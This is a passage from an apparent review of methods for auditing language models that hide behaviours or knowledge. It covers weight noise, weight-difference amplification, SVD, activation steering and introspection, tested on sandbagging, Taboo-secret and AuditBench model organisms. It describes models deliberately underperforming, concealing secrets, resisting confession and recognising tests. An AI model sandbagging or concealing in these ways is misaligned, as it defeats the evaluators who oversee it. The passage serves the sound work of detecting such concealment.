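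Noise didn't help the prefill method much either, in which the opening of the model's answer is already written. The auditor guessed the secret word 4.3% of the time without noise and 4.7% with it. For the encoded instruction, which the model already revealed without noise, adding noise lowered the score from 95.9 to 92.3.

### Gains that appear without sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried noise on two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that they had built for a blind audit. They ran this test after the audit, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. "Cedar" imitated a weaker model on a range of tests, while "Oak" underperformed only on a hacking test. The researchers put the noise into small added sets of weights. They first checked that this method reproduced the original effect on models prompted to do badly, and found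 ratios of about 2.

On the trained models, the effect nearly disappeared. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where it was performing well. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the two sets of ratios overlap heavily. Even when the researchers gave the models their passwords, noise often raised their scores almost as much as it did without the passwords.

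An average of 1.094 is just above the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models in their 15 combinations (1.00 to 1.07), and below their lowest ratio for a sandbagging model, 1.18. They argued that gains under noise are distinctive enough that an auditor doesn't need an honest model for comparison. With a threshold of 1.18, an auditor would probably not have flagged Cedar and Oak on most tests.

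This weakness comes partly from the ratio itself, because the locks lowered Cedar's and Oak's scores less than a prompt lowered the earlier models' scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Cedar scored 75% without its password and 90% with it, so removing the lock completely would give a ratio of only 1.20. On the hacking test, the scores were 31% and 58%, for a ratio of 1.87. Cedar's best ratio under noise on BIG-Bench Hard was about 1.25, so one noisy version did at least as well as the unlocked model. Some of that will be luck, because it was the best of many runs.

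The measure of recovery that Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use for their own interventions takes the size of the gap into account:

*R = (score after intervention − locked score) / (honest score − locked score)*

If noise raised Cedar's score from 75% to 84%, the ratio would be only 1.12, but *R* would be 0.6, meaning that noise recovered 60% of the hidden performance. If noise scrambled a model's answers and so raised its score from 5% to 25% when its honest score was 90%, the ratio would be 5 but *R* would be only 0.24. But calculating *R* requires the honest score, which an auditor of a real model does not have.

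Taylor and colleagues also compared each model's score on each test with that of the original Llama model, before any of the new training. Noise helped more when a model had fallen further below the original (a correlation of 0.74), and this relationship was about the same with or without the password. Oak, for example, scored 80% on BIG-Bench Hard both with and without the password, against 88% for the original. Nobody had trained it to sandbag on that test, so its training had apparently lowered its score by accident, and noise recovered some of the loss.

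They conclude that noise detects underperformance in general and does not distinguish deliberate failure from accidental failure. The correlation probably overstates the evidence for this somewhat, because both quantities depend on the same score without noise. An unlucky low score makes the model look further below the original and also raises its ratio. But the gains in unlocked models support the same conclusion without relying on the correlation.

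This finding is compatible with the principle that noise should not substantially improve a model that is already performing at its best, because an accidentally damaged model is also performing below its best. The distinction between damage and deception may not matter to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, but an auditor who reports that a model is deceiving its testers needs more evidence than a higher score under noise.

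### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the experiments count success differently. The improvement ratio uses only the best of hundreds of noisy runs, while Cywiński and colleagues average over all the replies. Suppose one noise pattern in a hundred completely stops a model from concealing. Tice and colleagues' method would then probably show full recovery, whereas Cywiński and colleagues' would show a rise of about one percentage point. When Tice and colleagues tried up to 100 seeds, the best score kept rising until it approached the model's honest level.

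But when the secret is a word, an auditor has no answer key and so cannot identify the best run. Noise could therefore disrupt concealment equally often in both kinds of experiment and still be useful only for test scores. Researchers could check whether the rare successes exist by comparing how many noisy copies of the "gold" model say the word with how many noisy copies of the original Gemma model do.

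The length of the answer matters too. If noise has a 1% chance of spoiling each token, a one-letter answer stays intact 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution does so only 13% of the time. This may help explain why noise did so well on multiple-choice tests and so badly on the locked model's competition problems. Noise can still help with longer answers, as it did on GSM8K. Taylor and colleagues also saw gains on multi-step tasks with tools, although the results were more erratic and each run cost more. Length cannot explain the failure on secret words, which are only a token or two long.

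Whether an edit undoes concealment can also depend on the type of concealment. Tan and colleagues compared four ways of making a model sandbag: a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and circuit-breaking. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and a school science test. In each model, they took the average difference between its activations when answering honestly and when sandbagging, then reset the activations along that single direction to their honest value at one layer. For the first three types, this edit worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. For circuit-broken models it failed at every layer, because that training changes the activations in many directions and at many layers together.

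If concealment often depends on one direction, random noise is a poor tool against it. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a random push to those numbers has, on average, only about 1/64 of its length along any one chosen direction (64 is the square root of 4,096). Noise strong enough to have much effect along the crucial direction will therefore disturb everything else far more. The push is also as likely to strengthen the concealment as to weaken it. Fine-tuned concealment can withstand hundreds of random pushes and still fail after one targeted edit. The calculation applies directly to noise on activations and only roughly to noise on weights, but in both cases a model's resistance to noise is weak evidence that its concealment is deeply embedded.

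The calculation does not explain why noise works so well on models prompted to do badly, since an edit along one direction also worked on them. Perhaps these models are easier to disrupt because they have to keep following an unusual instruction against their normal training, and noise can interfere with this in many different ways. Models trained to underperform without a password don't depend on such an instruction, because underperforming is their normal behaviour when the password is missing.

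Tice and colleagues acknowledge that sandbagging that arises in a model's main training might be more complex than the sandbagging they planted. They suggest trying many more noise patterns, which takes little compute for short tests. But every extra pattern gives an honest model another chance to score higher by luck, so the threshold for suspicion has to rise with the number of patterns.

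## Does amplifying a weight change bring out what a model conceals?

An auditor who has two versions of a model can use the difference between their weights to see which way training moved the model, then push it further in that direction instead of a random one. Hopkins and colleagues amplified the change that turns an ordinary chat model into one that reasons before it answers. Two of their four kinds of planted secret then came out more often, while random changes of the same size had no effect on those two.

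### Adding more than the whole difference

The experiments used Qwen3-VL models in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion weights. Each size comes in two versions. The Instruct version answers straight away, while the Thinking version first writes out its reasoning in a passage called a thinking trace. The versions share all their training up to the point where one of them learns to reason, so subtracting one set of weights from the other isolates the effect of reasoning training:

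*τ = θ_thinking − θ_instruct*

The amplified model's weights are *θ_instruct + ατ*, so it is the Instruct model at *α* = 0 and the Thinking model at *α* = 1. At *α* = 2, the weights are twice as far from the Instruct model as reasoning training moved them. Hopkins and colleagues call any model with *α* above 1 an overthinking model.

*τ* comes from reasoning training alone, so it should contain nothing about "gold" or any other planted secret. Amplifying it can damage the model or make it reason more, but should not add the secret word or magnify a bias left by the Taboo fine-tuning.

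Large values of *α* turn the text into fragments. To delay this, the researchers scaled *τ* by a separate coefficient in each layer. They tried leaving the late layers alone, shrinking the change steadily from layer to layer, and several schemes based on Fisher information, which estimates how much a model's output probabilities shift when its weights change slightly. The best scheme amplified most in layers that reasoning training had changed a lot but where moving further in the same direction had little effect on the output. On the gender models, the Fisher schemes improved coherence by only about 10% over amplifying every layer equally. The useful range of *α* was roughly 1.3 to 2.5, because the models mostly didn't reveal their secrets at lower values and were too incoherent to reveal them at higher ones.

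### Two secrets that random changes did not bring out

Hopkins and colleagues varied *α* from 0 to 4 under six weighting schemes and collected 256 answers for each combination. They also made random changes to the weights that matched the size of *τ*, either layer by layer or over the whole model. Three of the secrets were the secret word, the encoded instruction and the user's gender from the work of Cywiński and colleagues. For the fourth, they put the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into metadata in the prompt and checked whether the model admitted to using this hint.

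On Taboo, the 8-billion-weight model disclosed "gold" in 3.1% of answers at *α* = 1 and in 25.5% at *α* = 2 with the best weighting. On the Secret Side Constraint, disclosure by the 32-billion-weight model rose from 0% to 18.8% at *α* = 2.5. Random changes did not increase disclosure of either secret. But large random changes worked about as well as amplified reasoning, or better, at bringing out the user's gender and the hint in the prompt.

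These figures are the best of many combinations, so luck has inflated them somewhat. But with 256 answers, a rate of 25.5% has a margin of error of only about five points, and luck alone would not raise 3% to 25% even in the best of a few dozen settings. The study also found that disclosure peaked at some *α* above 1 in nine of ten cases. This is weak evidence for amplification because the study tested many settings above 1 and only one at exactly 1, so the peak would usually fall above 1 even if amplification did nothing.

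The result for the hint fits the earlier evidence that noise works best on concealment that depends on the prompt. The result for gender is more surprising, since noise had helped Cywiński and colleagues only slightly on their version of that secret. They had added noise to the activations of a Gemma model at one layer, whereas Hopkins and colleagues changed the weights throughout Qwen models. The gender result may also be less surprising than it seems, because Hopkins and colleagues describe only models trained to treat the user as female, so a damaged model that defaults to "woman" would always be right.

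The study's highest disclosure rates, 97.7% on gender and 53.4% on the encoded instruction, came from combining amplification with an opening in which the model appears to start checking what it knows. Openings that led directly to the secret became less effective as *α* rose. On Taboo, amplification worked better alone (25.5%) than with an opening (9.4%).

For the 8-billion-weight Taboo model, 52.7% of the disclosures of the secret word appeared only in the thinking trace, so an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed them.

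### Did the model recall "gold" or guess it?

In Hopkins and colleagues' *α* = 2 trace, the model first states that the word is "money", then rejects it as too generic. It reaches "gold" by way of "bullion", "coins" and the question about a "rush". An auditor who did not know the secret word would have four candidates and no obvious reason to prefer "gold".

A model that was simply recalling the word would not need to go through the others. But recall could also produce this search in a model trained never to say "gold". The association with gold might lead the model to reason about money and metal, while its training against saying the word makes it keep turning to substitutes.

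The scoring leaves the question open. The researchers used keyword matching and language-model judges, which they checked against human annotators. A keyword match counts "gold" however the model arrived at it, and a long trace that tries many nouns has more chances to include the right one. Amplification makes such traces more common. The Fisher-weighted schemes produced up to eight times as much backtracking ("wait", "actually") as equal weighting, and up to 50 times as much as random changes.

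This weakens the comparison with random changes, which shows that the direction of *τ* matters but not why. Amplified reasoning may undermine concealment, or it may just make the model try more words. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three mechanisms but have tested none of them: a more intensive search through possible continuations, long deliberation that activates associations a quick answer would not, and a conflict between reasoning and concealment. A more intensive search would raise the number of correct guesses even in a model that conceals nothing.

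The missing comparison with a model that does not hold the secret could use the original Thinking model, but that model has not been trained to play Taboo and might treat the prompt differently. Models that hide "moon" or "flag" would be better, because they have learned to play the same game and to avoid saying their secret word. If the "moon" model mentioned gold in 1% of its answers at *α* = 2, a mention of gold would be about 25 times as likely from a model that is hiding that word. If the rate were 20%, the auditor would learn almost nothing from a mention.

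*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for another method. The researchers briefly fine-tuned between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards a behaviour to see how readily it emerged. The fine-tuning distinguished models with the hidden behaviour from controls that differed only in lacking it, but prefill attacks did not.

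A low rate in the "moon" model would show that the planted word influenced the trace, but the "gold" model might still have written clues under that influence and then inferred the word from them. To test this, an experimenter could cut the "gold" trace just before the question about a rush, give it to the "moon" model, and measure how often that model continues to "gold". If it often did, the visible clues were enough to infer the word, and the secret had its influence earlier, when the "gold" model chose them. If it rarely did, the "gold" model was using information that was not in the visible text. Either result would be evidence of the secret, but only the second would look like direct recall.

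The model is less likely to have guessed the encoded instruction, which has too many possible values. But the instruction is in the prompt, and a capable model that reasons at length may decode it without special training. Fine-tuning added the habit of obeying it silently. The rise to 18.8% therefore probably reflects a failure to stay silent, which is what an auditor wants, although the model did not have to retrieve anything from its weights.

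### False statements from the same models

At intermediate values of *α*, the gender models often confused themselves with the user. One 8-billion-weight model wrote "Since I'm a woman" and then reasoned about "people like me". Hopkins and colleagues suspect that amplification simply damaged the models. But Cywiński and colleagues had to train a similar mix-up out of their own gender models, so amplification may have brought back an old confusion. The model's claim to be a woman is false, but it contains the planted information, attached to the wrong person. An auditor could reasonably conclude from it that the training had something to do with women and still get the secret wrong.

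As *α* rose, the models also began switching to Chinese, even though the prompts were in English. From *α* = 3 all of them did so occasionally, and in one trace the model said that the question was in Chinese. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the switching to the large role of Chinese in Qwen's training. The gender models also increasingly assumed that the user was Chinese, a belief nobody had planted. At *α* = 4 the Taboo model repeated the word "is" and produced fragments of a sentence about a secret.

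These errors matter because the experimenters could tell them from disclosures only by knowing the secret. When the model treats the user as a Chinese woman, one of those beliefs was planted and the other is a by-product of amplification, but they read alike in the transcript. Hopkins and colleagues recommend that auditors try random changes first, then amplified reasoning if disclosure does not rise. To follow that advice, an auditor has to recognise a disclosure, which is easy when the secret is known to be "gold" and much harder when it is unknown.

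### Amplifying the output scores

Auditors can apply the same arithmetic to the training that they suspect, by comparing the model before and after it. The method from Goodfire, now often called logit diff amplification, adds *α* times the change in each token's score to the trained model's score, so *α* = 0 leaves the trained model as it is. In terms of probabilities, this becomes

*p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α*

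where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. What counts is the ratio by which training changed a token's probability. Suppose training raised a token from 0.1% to 1%, a factor of ten, and treat all other tokens as one alternative. At *α* = 1 the token's weight is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and that of everything else is 0.99 × (0.99 / 0.999), or about 0.98. The token's share is 0.1 / 1.08, or about 9%. At *α* = 2 it is 51%.

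| Change in training | Before | After | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token becomes ten times as likely | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 51% | 99.9% |
| Common token becomes slightly more likely | 20% | 25% | 31% | 37% | 58% |
| Very rare token becomes ten times as likely | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Training suppresses a token | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% | almost 0 |

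The calculation explains why the method is good at finding rare behaviour. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. Without amplification, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With *α* at only 0.3, one in 30 was, and the answers were still coherent.

It also explains why the text breaks down when *α* is large. A vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, most of them with tiny probabilities that training shifts up or down for no particular reason. A token that happens to rise tenfold from 0.0001% is still unlikely at *α* = 2 but takes half the probability at *α* = 5. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that the text may lose coherence before amplification is strong enough to reveal a weak trace of training. Instead of sampling amplified text, they run both models on the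 same ordinary text, find the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each one recurs. On models with planted biases, this found words related to about a third of the biases.

The right strength also varies between models. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for a backdoored model and 20 for an early snapshot of a training run, because models need more amplification when training has changed their scores less. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing amplified models by how far their output probabilities have moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. Six fine-tuned versions of one base model had about the same failure rate at the same KL divergence.

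As the last row of the table shows, if fine-tuning has taught a model to avoid a word, amplifying the fine-tuning makes the word even less likely, which is a problem for anyone looking for secrets. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* therefore goes the other way when looking for failures that fine-tuning suppressed, moving from the fine-tuned model back to the base model and beyond it. That is reasonable for something the model could already do before the fine-tuning, but it would not work for "gold" in the Taboo model, because the same fine-tuning planted the word and taught the model to withhold it. Reversing that fine-tuning would remove the secret along with the concealment, and amplifying it would strengthen both.

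### Amplification magnifies accidents of training too

Training changes a model in more ways than its designers intended, and amplification does not separate the intended changes from the rest. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to models fine-tuned on invented facts about five subjects, including cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. They gave the models an empty prompt or a word such as "The", without the usual chat formatting. To keep very rare tokens from dominating the output, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token.

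The amplified models wrote out many of the planted facts, including names and numbers. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and subject, the average grade was at least 4 out of 5, and a grade of 4 required at least two specific facts. Amplification clearly contributed, raising Qwen3-32B's average grade from 1.82 to 3.49. Part of that gain came from the limit on unlikely tokens, which had hurt the unamplified model. Without the limit, the grade rose less, from 3.13 to 3.96. None of these models had learned to hide the facts, so the experiment shows that amplification recovers what training taught, but not whether it overcomes concealment.

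A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing. She researched cakes in one model's text, chaired a drug-approval committee in another's, and studied ancient building materials in a third's. Nobody had planted her deliberately; the researchers found that the language model that wrote the training documents had reused her across unrelated subjects. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents.

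An auditor could easily mistake her for the secret. Her name is specific and recurs, and the fine-tuned model did learn it, while the original model doesn't produce it. Her frequency would also be misleading, because she appeared only 0.5% of the time in the cake documents but in 49% of the amplified texts from the cake models. Kocher and colleagues found a similar by-product when they sorted the boosted tokens of a related model into groups. One group consisted almost entirely of pieces of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents.

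Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) reports using amplification on a commercial model. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and with an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by falsifying company records to its own advantage. Sonnet 4.5 already often remarked that such scenarios looked like tests. Amplification made it do so more often and earlier, including in a case where the unamplified model had started on the task without comment. Anthropic says this suggests that the model may represent the fact that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it.

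All of these scenarios were tests, so the amplified model was right whenever it called one a test. A model with an exaggerated habit of suspecting tests would have been right just as often. To separate recognition from habit, the auditor would also need to give the amplified model ordinary requests and count how often it calls them tests. The system card describes another exaggerated habit, bluntness, which was the most notable effect of amplification on other evaluations. For example, the model offered a user who was wrong a "reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably came from training the model to flatter people less.

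Goodfire's experiment on a training run shows that amplification can correctly predict a behavior while exaggerating how often it will occur. After 5% of a training stage, a small OLMo model refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. The amplified snapshot complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of the stage, the ordinary model complied once in 100. Amplification showed where training was heading but overstated the final rate fourfold, and the snapshot itself had no detectable tendency to comply that amplification could have revealed.

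### Rescoring a transcript with the ordinary model

An auditor can correct for exaggeration by calculating how likely the ordinary model would have been to write the amplified transcript. The auditor runs the transcript through the ordinary model and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of steering a model's output scores during audits, reports the probability of each token in this way.

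With many transcripts, the same calculation yields an estimate of how common a behaviour is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from an altered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

*estimated rate = (1/k) Σ [p_original(x) / p_altered(x)] × h(x)*

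Here *k* is the number of answers, and *h(x)* is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The token that amplification raised from 1% to about 9% will appear about 92 times in 1,000 samples. Each appearance counts as 1/9.25, or about 0.11, so the total is about 10 in 1,000, the ordinary rate of 1%. Angell and colleagues altered their models with activation steering and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the formula works for any altered model whose probabilities are known.

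The correction fails if the amplified model rarely or never writes the answers that the original model would give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that a few answers can then receive enormous weights and ruin the estimate, even though the behaviour has become more frequent. Excluding unlikely tokens, as Brzozowski and colleagues do, makes this worse, because the excluded answers can never appear in the sample. Long answers are also difficult, because small differences multiply across tokens. If every token is only 10% less likely under the original model than under the amplified one, a 200-token answer gets a weight of less than one in a billion.

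Rescoring measures how likely the ordinary model is to say something, not whether it is true. A low score is no reason to dismiss a confession, because a model that has learned not to state a secret will give it a low probability. A fluent confabulation, meanwhile, may score quite high.

It would be more informative to take the "gold" trace and compare the probabilities that two models, one hiding "gold" and the other hiding "moon", assign to each token with their ordinary weights. Once the trace has reached "California", almost any model would continue with "Gold Rush", so the probability of "Gold" would reveal little. The probability of "rush" would reveal more. If the "gold" model gave it a much higher probability at that point than the "moon" model did, the secret was already guiding the search before the word "gold" appeared.

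### Separating a secret from its concealment

The difficulty with the Taboo model, that one fine-tuning run teaches both the secret and the concealment, would disappear if an auditor could split the weight change and keep only the part that holds the secret. In 2026, researchers tried a simple way of doing this, described in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables. For the change that fine-tuning made to one block of weights,

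*ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each term responds to one input pattern *v* by pushing the output in one direction *u*, and the singular value *σ* is the strength of the push. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The researchers kept only the first term for each block and added it to the original model.

They tested this on models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it, and all were then trained not to confess. In one of the models they examined closely, a single term dominated most blocks. They guessed that the strongest term held the behaviour and the weaker ones held the training against confessing, but said they knew of no strong theoretical reason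 for training to divide the two so neatly.

Each reduced model answered 15 questions inviting it to confess to unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible habits, and the attempt succeeded if one was right. The success rate was between 85% and 98% for models trained on documents, and between 18% and 38% for models trained on conversations. One of ten proposals could be right by luck, but both groups cover the same 14 behaviours, so luck cannot explain success rates much above those of the conversation-trained models.

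One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to confess, the full model wrote that it sometimes hedged too much. Reduced to the strongest terms, it wrote that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas. The second answer is close to the truth, and an auditor could check it on the unaltered model.

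The gap between the two groups has an explanation less favourable to the method than the guess about strong and weak terms. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models already confessed 59% of the time, and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. The documents state the behaviour in words that a model can repeat, whereas a model that has only seen examples may not be able to describe what it does, and removing the concealment would not give it that ability. The researchers make this point themselves, and add that the weight changes in the conversation-trained models were less concentrated in one term.

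Earlier work gives the idea some support. *Watch the Weights* found that the strongest terms of a weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours, and used them to detect backdoors. But AuditBench is a favourable test because each model has one hidden behaviour and was fine-tuned with LoRA, which limits each weight change to a small number of terms. When the researchers tried the method on a model with 52 planted biases, keeping only the strongest term revealed none of them, and keeping two or three terms revealed three. In a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that the ten strongest terms accounted for only 10% to 19% of the variance in the weight difference, so keeping one term would discard most of the weight change.

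*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a related method for finding backdoors that examines only the weights each layer uses to write its results into the model's running state. The method cannot detect fine-tuning that changes only how the layers read that state.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the single-term method with what it calls adversarial decoding. Adversarial decoding amplifies the difference between the output scores of the fine-tuned model and a reference model, to make tokens that are normally too unlikely to be sampled more likely to appear. It matched the single-term method on AuditBench. It also worked without the original model, using a reference model with a prompt about safety instead, so auditors could use it on models whose earlier versions are unavailable.

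The choice of reference also changes what the auditor amplifies. If the reference is the original model, the difference shows what fine-tuning changed. If it is a safety-prompted model, the difference includes the effect of the prompt, and amplifying it pushes the text towards whatever the prompt discourages. This might make even a model with no hidden behaviour write something alarming, so comparison with a clean model is most important for this version of the method, which requires the least access to a model.

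## Does steering surface the model's knowledge or insert the auditor's?

Random noise rarely pushes a model in a useful direction, and amplification needs a second version of the model. Activation steering needs only one model and lets the auditor choose the direction. But some directions encode a specific answer, and a model steered along one may state the answer the auditor inserted, regardless of what it was hiding.

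### Computing a direction and adding it

To make an honesty vector, an auditor collects pairs of texts that differ only in honesty, such as two answers to the same question, and compares the activations, *h*, that they produce at one layer:

*v = average(h, honest texts) − average(h, dishonest texts)*

While the model answers questions, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the chosen layer, usually for every token:

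*h′ = h + αv*

The subtraction cancels whatever the honest and dishonest texts have in common and leaves their differences in the vector, including ones the auditor did not intend. If the honest examples were all longer, the vector would also push the model towards long answers. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) showed that adding positive multiples of such a vector made a Llama 2 model more honest, and adding negative multiples made it less honest.

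The auditor also has to choose a layer and a strength. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* (2026) tested steering at each layer of Llama 3.3 70B while the model was instructed to deceive. A judging model scored its honesty at about 23 out of 100 without steering and between 62 and 77 with it. The effect peaked sharply near layer 26 of 80. In a Qwen model with 64 layers, the best layers were around layer 32, so settings found on one model do not carry over to another.

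The researchers picked the settings that produced the most honest answers while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. They could do this because they had written the scenarios and knew what an honest answer looked like. An auditor who tuned the settings on the suspected secret would choose the ones that produced the most convincing confession.

### A vector for "gold" in a model that hides "moon"

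Suppose an auditor suspects that a Taboo model is hiding "gold" when it is hiding "moon". The auditor makes a vector by contrasting the prompt "Please talk about gold" with "Please talk about anything", adds it to the model's activations, and asks for the secret word. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a "cat" vector made from similar prompts caused a model to discuss cats unprompted. The "moon" model would probably talk about gold, and the auditor might take this as confirmation.

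The effect is easiest to calculate after the last layer. There, leaving aside a rescaling step, the model gets each token's score by multiplying the activations by a list of numbers, *u*, that belongs to that token. Steering therefore multiplies the odds of "gold" against "moon" by

*exp(α(u_gold − u_moon)·v)*

Suppose the unsteered model gives "moon" a probability of 1% and "gold" 0.1%, with the rest going to refusals and hints, and the vector adds 2*α* to the score of "gold" and leaves the other scores alone. At *α* = 3, the weight of "gold" grows about 400-fold. Its probability rises to 29%, while that of "moon" falls to 0.7%. Steering therefore makes "gold" about 40 times as likely as "moon", when it had been only a tenth as likely.

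An honesty vector should behave differently. If it cuts the weight of refusals and hints to a hundredth of what it was and favors neither word, "moon" rises to 48% and "gold" to 5%, and the odds between them are still ten to one. Steering has made the model answer, but which answer it gives still depends on the model's own knowledge.

Even a perfect honesty vector could make the model say the wrong word. The prefill experiments with the "gold" model suggested that training had both taught the model to refuse and suppressed the secret word itself. If "moon" has become less likely than other nouns, removing the refusals will lead the model to say one of those instead.

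At earlier layers the calculation is less simple, but an auditor can test a vector by giving it to models with different secrets:

| Vector | What a model hiding "moon" would write | What a model hiding "gold" would write |
|---|---|---|
| "Gold" | "gold" | "gold" |
| "Moon" | "moon" | "moon" |
| Honesty, if it releases the secret | "moon" | "gold" |
| Honesty, if it only damages the model | nouns unrelated to its secret | nouns unrelated to its secret |

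Steering the "gold" model with the "gold" vector produces the right word, but this is an artifact because the vector would produce "gold" in any model. A vector draws on the model's knowledge only if it produces different words in different models.

A steering vector that isn't tied to a particular word can still favour one answer to a yes-or-no question. Casademunt and colleagues made one of their honesty vectors from a single pair of texts. A hidden instruction told the model to play a parenting expert who downplays signs that a child needs help. When a user asked whether it was designed to dismiss serious concerns, the honest reply began with "Yes" and the dishonest reply began with "No". These replies differ in honesty, but also in whether they agree with the user and whether they admit a harmful purpose. If an auditor adds this vector and asks an innocent model whether it has a hidden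 purpose, any of these differences could lead the model to say yes.

Steering can also insert a belief on purpose. If a model seems to suspect it is being tested, an auditor could steer it away from that suspicion and observe what it does. The result shows how the model acts under a belief the auditor supplied, which may be what the auditor wants to know. But the steering could also make the model more careless or more compliant. To tell these effects apart, the auditor would need to compare the results with those from an unrelated steering vector of the same size.

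### Can a model tell what someone has put into it?

If models could reliably notice inserted content, an auditor could ask a steered model whether "gold" was its own idea. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice such insertions. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. To make the vector for each thought, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words and subtracted the average for other words.

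Claude Opus 4.1, now several generations old, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, none of the commercial models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. The vectors did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the detections.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word. Lindsey explains this rule with the example of a model stimulated so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with "love", which is accurate even though the model has not recognised anything about its own state. The same thing happens when an auditor adds a "gold" vector and asks for a secret word, because the answer should be a noun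 and the vector makes "gold" a likely one.

Most trials failed, and some of the failures would mislead an auditor. After an injection of "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing and added that the ocean was calm. In another trial, it denied any injection, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked on the odd word. An injected concept can therefore shape a model's text even when the model sincerely reports detecting nothing.

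Lindsey also asked a vaguer question, whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. Most of the additional yes answers therefore didn't help identify what had been injected. An auditor who asks a steered model whether it is hiding something could get a similar increase in uninformative confessions.

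Random vectors, which stand for no known concept, had to be much stronger before the model noticed them, and even then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. It still named concepts such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these names, although it may really have detected the disturbance.

Later studies therefore measure detecting and naming separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports how often Gemma 3 27B detects an injection, how often it claims one that did not happen, and how often it both detects an injection and names the concept correctly. The researchers also started the model's answer with a claim of detection, then checked whether it could name the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports tens of thousands of trials on a Qwen and a Llama model, with claimed detections sorted into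 correct, wrong and vague. It argues that detection does not depend on content, so a model may detect a disturbance without identifying what it contains. If so, asking the model to separate the auditor's content from its own will not work well.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This is the clearest evidence that steering with content can create false testimony, because the model had not written the word and claimed the intention only after the injection.

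One precaution is to stop steering before the model answers. In the main experiments of *Latent Introspection*, the model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so the vector could not directly push a word into the answer. It could still affect the answer through the model's stored activations for the earlier text. An auditor can also measure how easily steering produces a chosen falsehood. *Steering Awareness* (2025) paired 150 factual questions with plausible wrong answers, made a vector for each wrong answer, and counted how often the steered model gave it. An auditor could do the same with words that a model is known not to be hiding, such as "flag" and "gold". If steering produces these as easily as the suspected secret, "moon", then producing "moon" is not evidence that the model was hiding it.

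### Honesty vectors on censored models

Honesty vectors carry less content, and the censored Chinese models are a good test of what these vectors release. Casademunt and colleagues tried the parenting vector described above and another made from 306 pairs. In each pair, an assistant made the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Because the assistant's words were identical, subtraction cancelled them and left mainly the effect of the instruction.

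The researchers tuned the layer and strength on their ten practice questions. They tried layers halfway and three quarters of the way through each model. They tried only strengths of 1 and 2 because stronger steering noticeably degraded the text. Both vectors raised the honesty score by similar amounts, but only the one made from 306 pairs also reduced false claims, so they chose it for the main test.

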